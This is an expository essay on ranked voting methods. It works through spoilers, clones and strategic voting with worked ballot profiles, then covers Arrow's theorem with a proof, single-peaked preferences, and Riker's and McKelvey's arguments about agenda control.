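# How Extra, Duplicate and Misleading Options Change the Winner under Ranked Voting, and What Arrow's Theorem Implies for Choosing a Method

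## Ranked ballots and how a losing option can matter

Ranked voting is a family of methods for group decisions in which each voter puts the options in order of preference instead of naming one favourite. Some cities and states elect officials this way, and some committees, clubs and volunteer projects use it to choose a motion, a treasurer or a new colleague. The methods differ in how they turn the rankings into a winner, and in how adding a losing option affects the result. Under every ranked method in ordinary use, adding a losing option sometimes changes which of the others wins, although common sense suggests it should not.

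The options may be candidates, policies or rival wordings of one resolution. A ballot here is the ranking a voter submits. A profile is the full collection of ballots in one election, usually shown as a table that gives each ranking with the number of voters who cast it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, a survey of the field, distinguishes between assuming that voters rank sincerely and assuming that they submit whatever ranking they expect to bring them the best result. For now, we assume that they rank sincerely.

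Suppose 100 voters rank three options, L, C and R. Picturing these as candidates of the left, centre and right helps, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | L | C | R |
| 36 | R | C | L |
| 14 | C | L | R |
| 12 | C | R | L |

Suppose only L and C are on the ballot at first. The 38 voters in the top row choose L and everybody else chooses C, so C wins by 62 to 38. Then R enters the race, and nobody changes their mind about L and C.

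### Four counts of the same ballots

Plurality, the method behind most American elections, counts first choices only. L has 38, R has 36 and C has 26, so L wins.

Instant runoff, which US law usually calls ranked-choice voting, works in rounds. An option with a majority of first choices wins at once. Otherwise, the count eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and moves each of its ballots to the next option on that ballot. The rounds repeat until one option holds a majority of the ballots still being counted. Here C is eliminated first. Fourteen of C's ballots move to L and twelve to R, and L wins by 52 to 48.

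The Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, uses every position on the ballot. With n options, a first place earns n − 1 points, a second place n − 2, and so on down to zero for last place. C wins with 126 points, two from each of 26 voters and one from each of the other 74. L gets 76 + 14 = 90 and R gets 72 + 12 = 84.

A head-to-head comparison of two options counts how many voters rank each above the other. C beats L by 62 to 38, just as it did before R entered, and beats R by 64 to 36. L beats R by 52 to 48. An option that beats every other option head-to-head is a Condorcet winner, named after Borda's rival, the Marquis de Condorcet. A Condorcet method is any counting method that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The margin is the number of voters who prefer one option minus the number who prefer the other, so C's margin over L is 24.

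An option's Borda score can be calculated from Condorcet's head-to-head comparisons by adding up the votes it receives in all of them. C's score of 126, for example, is 62 plus 64. Condorcet instead counted how many comparisons an option wins. The two methods can disagree because, under Borda's, a landslide over one rival can make up for a narrow loss to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters in which one option beats all three of its rivals but loses the Borda count by 44 points to 38. The Borda winner loses to that option by one vote but beats the weakest option 21 to 0, while the Condorcet winner beats the weakest option only 14 to 7.

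In the 100-voter example the two agree on C, while plurality and instant runoff switch to L when R enters. The second row of the table shows why. All 36 of R's supporters rank C above L, and when R was absent their ballots gave C the election. Plurality ignores that part of their ranking. Instant runoff would use it if R were eliminated, but C is eliminated first, so R's supporters never get to choose between C and L.

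Something very similar happened in Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) gives the ballots for two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, and a Democrat, Mary Peltola. Begich had the fewest first choices, and after he was eliminated Peltola beat Palin by 91,277 votes to 86,044. On the same ballots, Begich beats each of the other two head to head. Real ballots are messier than the table above. In this election, 11,262 of Begich's supporters ranked nobody else, so their ballots became exhausted, meaning that they stopped counting once every option on them had been eliminated.

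### Spoilers, clones and cycles

A spoiler is a losing option whose removal from otherwise unchanged ballots would change the winner. R is a spoiler under plurality and instant runoff, because C would win if R were removed from all 100 ballots. C also loses under those two methods, but it is not a spoiler, because L beats R whether or not C is on the ballot. This profile has no spoiler under the Borda count or head-to-head comparison.

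People usually use "spoiler" to mean a minor candidate. The standard case is Florida in the 2000 presidential election, where George W. Bush finished 537 votes ahead of Al Gore under plurality while Ralph Nader took 97,488. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, think it reasonable to assume that enough of Nader's voters would have gone to Gore to reverse the result. Instant runoff handles a candidate like Nader well, because he would be eliminated early and his ballots would pass to those voters' next choices. R is a different sort of spoiler, with the second-largest block of first choices, and does harm under instant runoff because that block is large enough for R to outlast C.

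Authors define spoilers differently. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) considers the removal of one loser, which makes Palin a spoiler for Begich. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) extends this to elections for several seats, where the removal has to change the set of winners. Graham-Squire and McCune also count cases in which several losers must be removed at once, as does *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025). The difference can matter in a plurality election where one candidate has 45 votes and three like-minded opponents have 20, 18 and 17. Removing any one of the three leaves the stronger of the other two with at most 38 votes, which is not enough to win, but removing two lets the third win with 55.

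Holliday and Pacuit use a narrower definition. They count R as a spoiler for C that a voting method should prevent only if C would win without R, more voters prefer C to R than the reverse, and neither wins when R runs. R meets this definition too, since C beats R by 64 to 36. Their reason for including the second condition involves cycles and is explained below.

Clones are options that every voter ranks next to one another, though not necessarily in the same order. The idea comes from Tideman (1987), *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, which opens with an example from the author's childhood. When Tideman was twelve, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and, after a quick calculation, nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If each girl's supporters ranked the other girl second, the two were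 clones. In that case, Michelle would have beaten Tideman 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race. Instant runoff would also have elected Michelle, by eliminating Charlotte and transferring her 11 votes to Michelle.

Under the Borda count, by contrast, a clone helps its twin. If an option L′ is added to the earlier example and all 100 voters rank it immediately below L, L gains a point from every ballot, for a total of 190. C gains a point only from the 62 voters who rank C above L, and hence above L′, and ends on 188. L therefore wins, although C still beats L, R and L′ head to head. L′ finishes far behind with 90 points and is a spoiler. R's entry did not change the Borda winner, but adding a duplicate that nobody ranks first does.

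R is not a clone of C, because 14 voters put L between them. A guarantee against clones, which instant runoff can offer, therefore does not protect C from R. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) observes that exact clones are unlikely in a political election with many voters, because some will always have unusual preferences. As one measure of closeness, the paper proposes the share of voters who would have to be set aside to make two options clones. For C and R that share is 14 per cent. The average over all pairs in any three-option profile is a third, so by this measure C and R are fairly close.

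Head-to-head comparison has a difficulty of its own, which Condorcet himself discovered. Three voters rank three options as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 1 | Y | Z | X |
| 1 | Z | X | Y |

When two out of three voters prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, the result is a majority cycle. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but every option loses to another by a majority, so there is no Condorcet winner. Condorcet methods need a further rule for such cases, and they differ mainly in which rule they use.

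A cycle also guarantees a spoiler in the broad sense under any method that follows the majority when two options are left. If the method elects X, deleting the losing option Y from the ballots makes Z the winner, by two to one. If it elects Y or Z, deleting a different loser changes the winner in the same way. Holliday and Pacuit accept this and argue that it is not a fault. A majority prefers Y to Z, so Y's presence gives the group a real reason not to elect Z, and under their narrower definition Y is not a spoiler for Z. Even if that argument is persuasive, the winner has still changed because of an option that lost.

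### Three ways an extra option can act

In all of these cases, the rankings stay fixed and the extra option changes the result because of how the ballots are counted. Anyone who has the ballots can check for this by deleting an option and counting again. However, Foley and Maskin (2025) caution in *Condorcet Voting* that ballots from elections under other methods could mislead if many voters ranked strategically, and that the voting method can affect who chooses to run.

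People can also add, withdraw or duplicate an option to change which option wins, which is called strategic nomination. The young Tideman's nomination of Charlotte is a clear example. R could do the same by dropping out, which would make C the winner, and all of R's supporters prefer C to L.

Voters can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. Under instant runoff, six of R's 36 supporters could move C up to first place. C would then have 32 first choices to R's 30, so R would be eliminated first and C would beat L by 62 to 38. Those six voters would get their second choice instead of their last. Voters can also use burying, which means ranking a strong rival below options they like less to make the rival lose. If all 38 of L's supporters put R above C, R would beat C by 74 to 26, while C would still beat L and L would still beat R. The ballots would then contain a majority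 cycle that is absent from the voters' real preferences. In *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, Grofman treats adding or deleting options, misreporting preferences and controlling the order of votes as techniques for manipulating a committee.

Finally, the new option may change how voters rank the other options. It may draw attention to an issue they had overlooked, make one of its rivals look moderate, or have a name so like another that people mark the wrong line. Suppose R's arrival leads 13 of the 62 voters who ranked C above L to reverse that order. L now beats C head to head by 51 to 49, and deleting R from the finished ballots would not restore C's lead, because those 13 ballots still rank L above C. Whether this is a fault depends on why the 13 voters switched. The group may have decided better than before if they learned something true about C, but if they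 misread the ballot, L won by accident.

Ballots alone cannot show whether voters ranked the options as they meant to. *Complexities of Majority Voting*, an introductory text, distinguishes voters' preferences from what they declare on their ballots, and finding a gap between the two takes other evidence, such as interviews or experiments. Graham-Squire and McCune, who study ballot records, leave it to political scientists to assess the claim that voters find instant runoff confusing. A different counting method may keep R from making C lose when the rankings are accurate, but it cannot recover a ranking that a voter failed to record.

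### Committees, clubs and the main views

Most of this also applies outside public elections. Grofman defines a committee as any group that decides by voting, and small groups have often been more willing than governments to try unusual ways of counting votes. In *A Test Drive of Voting Methods*, Poundstone describes a student residence in Berkeley that rejected approval voting and later adopted a Condorcet method. Holliday and Pacuit report that by 2021 one online service had run more than 15,000 polls with Condorcet methods, though no government elections used them at the time.

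Such groups also tend to leave the list of options open. Debian's *Amendement constitutionnel*, a 2003 change to the rules of the volunteer project behind the Debian operating system, puts a resolution, each of its amendments and a default option on one ballot. Under Debian's constitution, any developer with enough sponsors can add another option. An amendment may differ from the original by a single clause, so near-clones are common there, even when nobody plans them.

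People have long disagreed about how a group should deal with these problems. Supporters of instant runoff, which *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) describes as widely endorsed in the United States, say that eliminating the weakest options one at a time lets people safely back a minor favourite and almost entirely removes the spoiler effect. Foley and Maskin, like other supporters of Condorcet methods, argue that an option a majority prefers to each of its rivals should win. Defenders of the Borda count, among whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Donald Saari and Michael Dummett, reply that a count should take into account the size of each of those majorities. Others would replace rankings with rating ballots, on which voters approve or score each option separately, because a voter's grade for one option need not change when another is added.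 The most sceptical argue that whoever controls the list of options controls the result under any count, and they rely on Arrow's theorem, a 1951 result about conditions that no ranked count can meet all at once.

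## What Arrow's theorem states and what follows from it

Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, found the theorem as a graduate student. He published a first version in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), followed by the book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), whose second edition restated the theorem's conditions in 1963. Arrow was working on a question from economics, whether a society could rank all the ways of dividing up its goods and work by combining its members' rankings. Voting was one way to try, but Condorcet's cycle showed that majority comparisons sometimes produce no ranking at all. Borda, Condorcet and their successors had studied the properties of particular methods. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts, Arrow instead started from properties that a method might need and asked which methods have them all.

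### The five conditions

The theorem covers counts that turn a profile into a group ranking of all the options, with ties allowed, rather than only a winner. The conditions in their now standard form are as follows.

- Unrestricted rankings: the count gives a result for every profile that voters could submit. There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties are allowed, so three voters can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles, and the count has to handle every one.
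- A complete and transitive group ordering: the group ranks or ties every pair of options, and if X is at least level with Y and Y is at least level with Z, then X is at least level with Z. A majority cycle violates this.
- The Pareto condition: if every voter ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the group's ordering of X and Y depends only on how voters order those two. If two profiles agree, voter by voter, about X and Y, the group must order X and Y the same way in both, however much the profiles differ about Z.
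- No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preference between any two options always becomes the group's, whatever the other voters want.

Arrow's theorem is that no count meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. With two options, majority rule meets them.

In Arrow's theorem, a dictator is a voter whose strict preferences the group always shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a committee of three in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the opinions of whoever sits nearest. Under majority voting, the committee always shares Zelig's strict preferences, so he counts as a dictator although he leads nobody. This is possible only because his habit limits which combinations of rankings can occur. When voters may submit any rankings, a dictator gets their way even if everyone else wants the opposite.

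The 1950 version did not assume the Pareto condition. Arrow required instead that moving an option up on some ballots, with no other change, should never make it lose a lead over another option, and that no result between two options should be fixed in advance. Together with IIA, these two requirements imply the Pareto condition. Since no result is fixed in advance, the group prefers X to Y in some profile. If X is moved to the top of every ballot in that profile, the group still prefers X to Y, by the first requirement. Everyone now ranks X above Y, so by IIA the group prefers X to Y whenever every voter does.

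Critics have objected more to the second condition, the group ordering. The economist James Buchanan complained in 1954 that Arrow was treating a group as if it were a person with consistent preferences. Arrow later answered that, without transitivity, a group's choice can depend on the path it takes to reach that choice. Relaxing the condition a little does not help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard proved that if the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, the other conditions leave only oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the group adopts whatever all the oligarchs strictly prefer and never goes against the strict preference of any one of them.

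### A proof using one pivotal voter

Geanakoplos (2005) proves in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* that any voting method that meets the first four conditions has a dictator. The proof only requires keeping careful track of how each voter ranks the options.

If every voter puts some option Y either first or last, the group must also put Y first or last. Otherwise, the group would rank some option X at least level with Y, and Y at least level with some other option Z. Suppose every voter who ranks X at or above Z now moves Z above X, leaving Y where it is. Because Y is at one end of every ballot, this changes nobody's ordering of X and Y, or of Y and Z. By IIA, the group still ranks X at least level with Y, and Y at least level with Z, so by transitivity it ranks X at least level with Z. But every voter now ranks Z above X, so by the Pareto condition the group must rank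 Z strictly above X, which is a contradiction.

Next, suppose every voter ranks Y last, so by the Pareto condition the group ranking also puts Y last. The voters then move Y from last to first on their ballots, one voter at a time. Once they have all done so, the group ranking must put Y first, so at some point Y leaves the bottom. Since Y is at one end of every ballot throughout, it must jump straight to the top. The voter whose move causes the jump is called the pivot. The first two rows below show the ballots just before and after that move.

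| Profile | Voters before the pivot | The pivot | Voters after the pivot | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y first | Y last | Y last | Y last |
| 2 | Y first | Y first | Y last | Y first |
| 3 | Y first | X, then Y, then Z | Y last | X above Y, Y above Z |

In profile 3 the pivot ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and the other voters order X and Z however they like. Every voter orders X and Y as in profile 1, where the group put Y last, so the group puts X above Y. Every voter orders Y and Z as in profile 2, where the group put Y first, so the group puts Y above Z. By transitivity, the group puts X above Z. By IIA, that result can depend only on how voters order X and Z, and the pivot is the only voter whose order of those two was specified. The group therefore puts X above Z whenever the pivot does. Since X and Z can be any two options other than Y, the pivot decides every pair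 that doesn't include Y.

That leaves the pairs that include Y. The same argument, with Z as the option that moves from last to first, yields a voter who decides every pair without Z, including X and Y. Between profiles 1 and 2, only the pivot's ballot changed, yet the group's ordering of X and Y changed too, so that voter must be the pivot. The pivot therefore decides every pair and is a dictator.

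With majority rule and three voters, for example, the pivot is the second to move. If the other two rank Z above X, the ballots in profile 3 are Y Z X, X Y Z and Z X Y, which is Condorcet's cycle. Majorities put X above Y and Y above Z, as the proof requires, but a majority also puts Z above X. Majority rule therefore avoids having a dictator only by failing to produce an ordering.

### Why IIA is not a test for spoilers

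Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) compares two sets of ballots over the same options. Many writers treat it as a ban on spoilers, but testing for a spoiler requires keeping the ballots fixed and changing the options.

Arrow is partly to blame for the confusion between IIA and a condition about removing candidates. To motivate IIA, he imagined that a candidate dies after the votes are in. He argued that the group should blot out the dead candidate's name and count the remaining rankings, since the result should not depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. But IIA compares results when voters' rankings differ, and here nobody's ranking of the survivors changes, so IIA does not apply. Yet a few paragraphs later in the same article, Arrow drew the distinction himself, remarking that IIA supposes "a fixed set of alternatives" and varies the preferences.

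His next illustration has the same problem. Two voters rank four options in the order X, Y, Z, W, and a third ranks them Z, W, X, Y. Here are the options' Borda scores, from three points for first place down to zero for last, with two changes made separately.

| What is counted | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original ballots | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Y removed and the ballots rescored | 4 | – | 4 | 1 |
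| Y moved to last place on every ballot | 7 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

Arrow used the first two rows, which test the effect of removing an option. X wins when Y is an option but ties with Z when Y is removed, even though every voter prefers X to Y. Comparing the first row with the third is a proper test of IIA, because the options and every voter's ordering of X and Z stay the same. X nevertheless loses its lead over Z.

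A count can fail one of these tests and pass the other. Suppose the group scores the original ballots once and, if Y dies, crosses out Y's total. X still beats Z by 7 to 5, and removing a loser can never change the winner, but the count fails IIA just as badly. Majority comparison satisfies IIA, because the result between two options depends only on how voters order those two, but when there is a cycle, removing a loser can change the winner.

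The two tests are linked under most ordinary counting methods, because putting an option last on every ballot has the same effect on the others as removing it. Foley and Maskin treat the two as equivalent, and Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defines a spoiler by how high voters rank a candidate instead of by whether the candidate runs. If every voter in the earlier 100-voter example moves R to last place, C has 62 first choices and wins under plurality and instant runoff, although nobody has changed how they rank L against C. R's effect on that election therefore shows that both methods fail IIA, but only because an option that everyone ranks last doesn't affect the result under either method.

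Paramesh Ray's *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* (1973) distinguished several conditions that had similar names. In *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, Blin (1976) credits Ray with clarifying how Arrow's condition relates to its namesakes in economics and psychology, and suggests "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" as a more accurate name. Bengt Hansson (1973) argued that Arrow had confused his own condition with another, but Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later defended Arrow.

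Blin also describes a case in which the two tests agree. A diner who knows nothing about a restaurant chooses steak over spaghetti, then learns that lobster is on the menu, takes this as a sign of a good kitchen, and asks for spaghetti. When an extra candidate changes voters' rankings in this way, the change of winner is not a fault under either IIA or a removal test on the finished ballots.

### What majority rule implies about removal

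Ranked methods in ordinary use cannot avoid spoilers altogether, and proving this does not require Arrow's theorem. Plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count and Condorcet methods all choose the option the majority prefers when only two remain, so each has a spoiler in any three-option cycle, such as the earlier example with X, Y and Z.

The argument extends to any number of options if no two of them tie head to head. If the winner loses head to head to some rival, removing every other option makes that rival win. Therefore, only a Condorcet winner can be safe against the removal of any combination of losers. Under a Condorcet method it is safe, because an option that beats all its rivals also beats any smaller set of them. Grofman proves a related theorem that when voters rank sincerely and a Condorcet winner exists, every Condorcet method satisfies his version of the independence criterion.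 Under other methods, removing losers can change the result whenever the Condorcet winner is not elected, as happened under instant runoff in Alaska in August 2022.

A group could try to avoid spoilers by not following the majority. It might weight some members' votes, or keep the status quo unless two thirds want a change. Arrow's theorem applies here too, after an extra step. Suppose a method always names a single winner, strikes removed options from the ballots before recounting, and chooses the option every voter prefers when there are only two. Suppose also that removing a loser never changes the winner. Then the winner among any three options also beats each of the other two alone, so the two-option results never form a cycle and therefore rank all the options. This ranking satisfies the Pareto condition, and it satisfies IIA because each two-option count uses only the voters' order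 of those two. By Arrow's theorem, one voter dictates the ranking.

*Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) skips this step and says that Arrow's theorem itself proves that, under every reasonable rule, removing a non-winning candidate can change the result. That conclusion is correct for methods that strike the removed candidate from the ballots and count them again, but not for the group that scores every candidate once and then deletes the removed candidate's total. The group's method respects unanimity and has no dictator, and removing a non-winning candidate never changes its result.

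### Whether a group should want IIA

IIA is not the same as freedom from spoilers, so it needs its own defence. Arrow offered one in 1950 with an example. A group agrees on a fair division of bread and wine in which wine lovers get more wine and less bread. Then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow felt that the wine lovers should not get extra bread as compensation, because "desires in conflict with reality are not entitled to consideration". In 1963 he added that a society can observe people's preferences among the options it has, but not their preferences about options it lacks.

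Both of Arrow's defences concern unavailable options, so neither answers a serious objection from Gerry Mackie, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that IIA also excludes information about options on the ballot. Whether Americans preferred Gore to Bush in 2000 should not depend on what they thought of Abraham Lincoln, who was not running. But IIA also forbids using what they thought of Nader, who was on the ballot. Nader's position in voters' rankings was as observable as Gore's or Bush's, and it might indicate how strongly voters felt about those two.

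Maskin argues that IIA is stricter than it needs to be to prevent spoilers and proposes a weaker condition. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) replies that even the weaker condition is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent them.

### Conclusions the theorem does not support

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that any counting method without a dictator violates some other condition for at least one possible profile or pair of profiles, so a given election may have no spoiler. Arrow made the same point about Condorcet's cycle, noting that "the paradox need not occur". For example, when 62 of 100 voters put the same option first, that option wins under plurality, instant runoff and every Condorcet method, and removing any other option does not change the winner.

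Methods also differ in how often they violate Arrow's conditions. A method fails a condition whether it violates it in one profile out of a million or in half of them. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* likens susceptibility to spoilers to failing IIA, but adds that some methods are much more susceptible than others. Under a Condorcet method, removing a losing candidate can change the winner only when there is no Condorcet winner, which has been rare in American ranked-choice elections. Measuring how rare requires ballot records, because a theorem about possible profiles can't show how often they occur.

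A group is left with dictatorship only if it insists on the other four conditions, and real groups never do. The Borda count gives up only independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), while majority comparison keeps IIA but doesn't guarantee an ordering. The theorem as stated covers only methods that use rankings alone, so it doesn't apply to rating ballots. William Riker concluded in 1982 that the theorem makes government by the will of the people incoherent, but that conclusion needs further premises about what elections are for and how often the conditions fail.

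Arrow took voters' preferences as given, so his theorem does not imply that voters will lie about them. In his book, he expressly set aside the problem of getting people to reveal their preferences.

### The separate theorem about lying

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about methods that pick a single winner from voters' rankings. If voters may submit any ranking, at least three options can win, and no single voter dictates the result, then in some profile a voter can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Blin states the theorem for three or more options without requiring that at least three of them can win. That is slightly too broad, because a method that takes a majority vote between two fixed options and ignores the rest gives nobody a reason to lie, however many options are on the ballot.

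The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of strategic voting that also shows its connection with IIA. One voter ranks four options A, B, C, D, and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. Under the Borda count, B wins by 8 points to 7. If the first voter insincerely moves B to last place, B drops to 6 points while A still has 7, so the voter's favourite, A, wins. This change also violates IIA, because A overtakes B although no voter has changed their order of the two.

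Satterthwaite showed that methods under which no voter can ever gain by lying correspond one to one with counts that satisfy the Pareto condition and IIA. Blin considers this the strongest reason for wanting IIA, and traces the idea back to Condorcet, who complained that his colleagues at the French Academy of Sciences could easily manipulate Borda's method. Borda is said to have replied that his system was meant for honest people. But the same theorem implies that a group with no dictator cannot have complete protection against lying, so it has to compare methods by how often lying helps a voter and how much the voter needs to know to do it.

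The theorem proves only that opportunities exist. In the 100-voter example, no voter acting alone could have gained anything under instant runoff. The six R supporters who could change the winner would have had to act together and have a fairly good idea of how the other 94 would vote.

### When the options lie along a line

In 1950 Arrow concluded that the condition to give up was unrestricted rankings, which requires a voting method to handle every possible set of rankings. A group does not need this condition if it knows in advance that its members' preferences have something in common. The Scottish economist Duncan Black had already found a useful restriction on rankings in 1948.

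When options are arranged along a line, for example from left to right or from cheap to expensive, a voter's ranking is single-peaked if the voter likes options less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa wants it hot and Mama wants it cold, with warm second for both, while Baby wants it warm, then hot, then cold. With three options, a profile is single-peaked exactly when no voter ranks the middle option last. In Condorcet's cycle each option is last on somebody's ballot, so no arrangement along a line can make the profile single-peaked.

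By Black's theorem, when every ranking is single-peaked along the same line, the Condorcet winner is M, the favourite of the median voter. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by the position of their favourites. Among the bears, M is warm porridge. More than half the voters have a favourite that is M or lies to its left, and they all prefer M to any option on its right. The same reasoning applies to options on the left, so M beats every other option head-to-head.

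Black also showed that, with an odd number of voters, majority comparisons then rank all the options without a cycle. On such profiles majority comparison meets all of Arrow's other conditions, provided the possible profiles are varied enough that nobody is always on the winning side, so the impossibility no longer holds. With an even number of voters, ties can make the result intransitive. Suppose one voter ranks three options C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. The voters tie on A against B and on B against C, yet both prefer C to A. Adding one fixed, fictitious ballot that is single-peaked along the same line prevents this.

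Single-peaked rankings prevent cycles, but they do not prevent spoilers under methods that can fail to elect the Condorcet winner. In the 100-voter profile of L, C and R, every ranking is single-peaked because nobody ranks C last, yet R is a spoiler under plurality and instant runoff. Adding the duplicate L′ beyond L on the line keeps every ranking single-peaked but changes the Borda winner from C to L. Ballots can also fail to be single-peaked when voters' real preferences are, as happens when L's supporters bury C and so rank the middle option last.

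Partisan elections seem to come close to satisfying the restriction. In the Alaska election, with Begich placed between Peltola and Palin, Foley and Maskin count 2 per cent of ballots that rank Palin > Peltola > Begich and 2.5 per cent that rank Peltola > Palin > Begich. About 30 per cent of voters ranked only one candidate, and their ballots cannot violate the restriction. Among the remaining 70 per cent, about one ballot in sixteen put the middle candidate last. Foley and Maskin report that in all 100 ranked-choice elections for state and federal office in Maine and Alaska with three or more candidates, the fit was good enough for a Condorcet winner to exist. This does not show that voters see politics as a line, because a Condorcet winner can exist even when the ballots fit no line.

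Committees have less reason to expect a good fit. Arrow thought that proposals in Congress for federal aid to education showed the cycle in pure form. The options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. These can be ordered by spending, but a cycle requires somebody to rank the middle option last. A member might do so if they preferred no aid to aid that left out the parochial schools. Rival amendments to a resolution, or candidates for a job who differ in experience, field and temperament, may have no obvious order at all.

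David Miller suggested in 1992 that discussion may make members' preferences single-peaked. Christian List and John Dryzek argued in 2003 that even when it doesn't, it can give preferences enough structure for a coherent decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and colleagues presented evidence in 2013 that deliberation sometimes has this effect. In a committee, this probably happens because members come to agree on what the dispute is about. If they agree that the issue is cost, they can order the options by cost while still disagreeing about how much to spend.

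## The view that control of the options is control of the result

A member who expects to lose an argument about cost has a reason to steer the meeting to another subject. William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, thought that much of politics consists of such moves, and he called the art of making them heresthetics. In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), he combined this idea with Arrow's theorem to argue that the result of a vote may reflect who arranged the options more than what the voters want.

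### Riker's case

In *Empirical social choice*, Kurrild-Klitgaard looks back at Riker's book after thirty years and picks out three claims to test: that majorities can cycle, that different methods give different winners, and that people can manipulate the outcome. These claims support one another in Riker's argument.

First, voting methods can disagree. The 100 voters in the earlier example elect L or C depending on the method. Anyone who says that these voters wanted L has to explain why plurality or instant runoff is the right way to find out what they wanted. There are respectable arguments for each method, and Arrow's theorem shows that no ranked method meets all of his conditions. The group's rules can settle which method to use, but then the winner partly reflects those rules.

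Cycles give the losing side a chance to win. Suppose a majority prefers a bill to the status quo. The bill's opponents will lose if the debate stays on its merits, so they look for an amendment on another issue that divides its supporters. If the amendment creates a cycle, every possible result would lose a majority vote to some other option, and the winner depends on the voting procedure. Because new issues can always be raised, losers always have a reason to keep looking.

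Finally, outsiders can't reliably detect any of this from the voting record. A vote for an amendment may come from someone who likes it or from someone who expects it to wreck the bill. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Riker wrote that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones". He needed to show only that manipulation is common enough, and hidden enough, to put every result in doubt, even if most votes are not manipulated.

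Riker used "populism" for the doctrine that voting reveals the will of the people and that governments ought to carry it out. He thought this doctrine was empty rather than wicked, because there may be no will for the vote to reveal. Under what he called liberalism, elections need only let voters remove their rulers from time to time, for good reasons or bad, because the risk of losing their jobs gives officials some reason to behave. He also wanted firm limits on what the winners could do. In the passage chosen for Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he calls inherited constitutional limits the main defence against populist excess. He thought that teaching the public about social choice theory would also help, but would take generations.

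### How the order of votes picks a winner

Many committees vote on two options at a time, and the winner of each vote faces the next option. With the three voters from the earlier cycle, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The chair decides which option to hold back for the final vote.

| First vote | Held back | Winner if voters are sincere | Winner if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | Z | Z | Y |
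| Y against Z | X | X | Z |
| Z against X | Y | Y | X |

If everyone votes sincerely, the option held back until the last vote always wins. In the top row, X beats Y and then loses to Z. A chair who wants Z to win only has to make the reasonable-sounding suggestion that the meeting "settle X and Y first".

Voters who look ahead can upset this plan. In the top row, the voter who ranks X first can see that if X beats Y, it will then lose to Z, their last choice, whereas Y would beat Z. This voter therefore supports Y against X, and Y wins. A chair who wants Z and expects such voting holds back X until the final vote instead. By changing the order, the chair can still get any of the three results, provided they know the rankings and can guess how people will vote.

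The chair loses this power when there is a Condorcet winner. In the 100-voter example, C wins its first comparison and every later one, wherever the chair puts it in the sequence. C still wins if voters look ahead, because a majority prefers it to any other result the sequence could produce.

### McKelvey's theorem

A three-option cycle gives the chair three possible results. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that far more are possible when policies vary on two or more scales at once, such as a pair of budgets. A series of majority votes can then lead from any proposal to any other. The theorem assumes that every point in the policy space can be proposed, that each voter sincerely votes for whichever of two proposals is nearer to their ideal point, and that for every proposal some majority prefers another.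 Liu, in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, explains that the whole space becomes a single cycle unless an equilibrium exists.

Suppose a club of three members sets its budgets for equipment and training, in thousands of dollars. Member 1 wants 6 for equipment and 4 for training, member 2 wants 16 and 4, and member 3 wants 11 and 13. The table shows three successive votes, starting from a sensible compromise.

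| Equipment, training | Distance from member 1's ideal | Distance from member 2's ideal | Distance from member 3's ideal | Who prefers it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | – |
| 11, 2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.0 | Members 1 and 2 |
| 2, 7 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 10.8 | Members 1 and 3 |
| 20, 17 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 | Members 2 and 3 |

Every change passes by two votes to one. But the club ends up spending more on both items than any member wanted, and all three members prefer the original budget.

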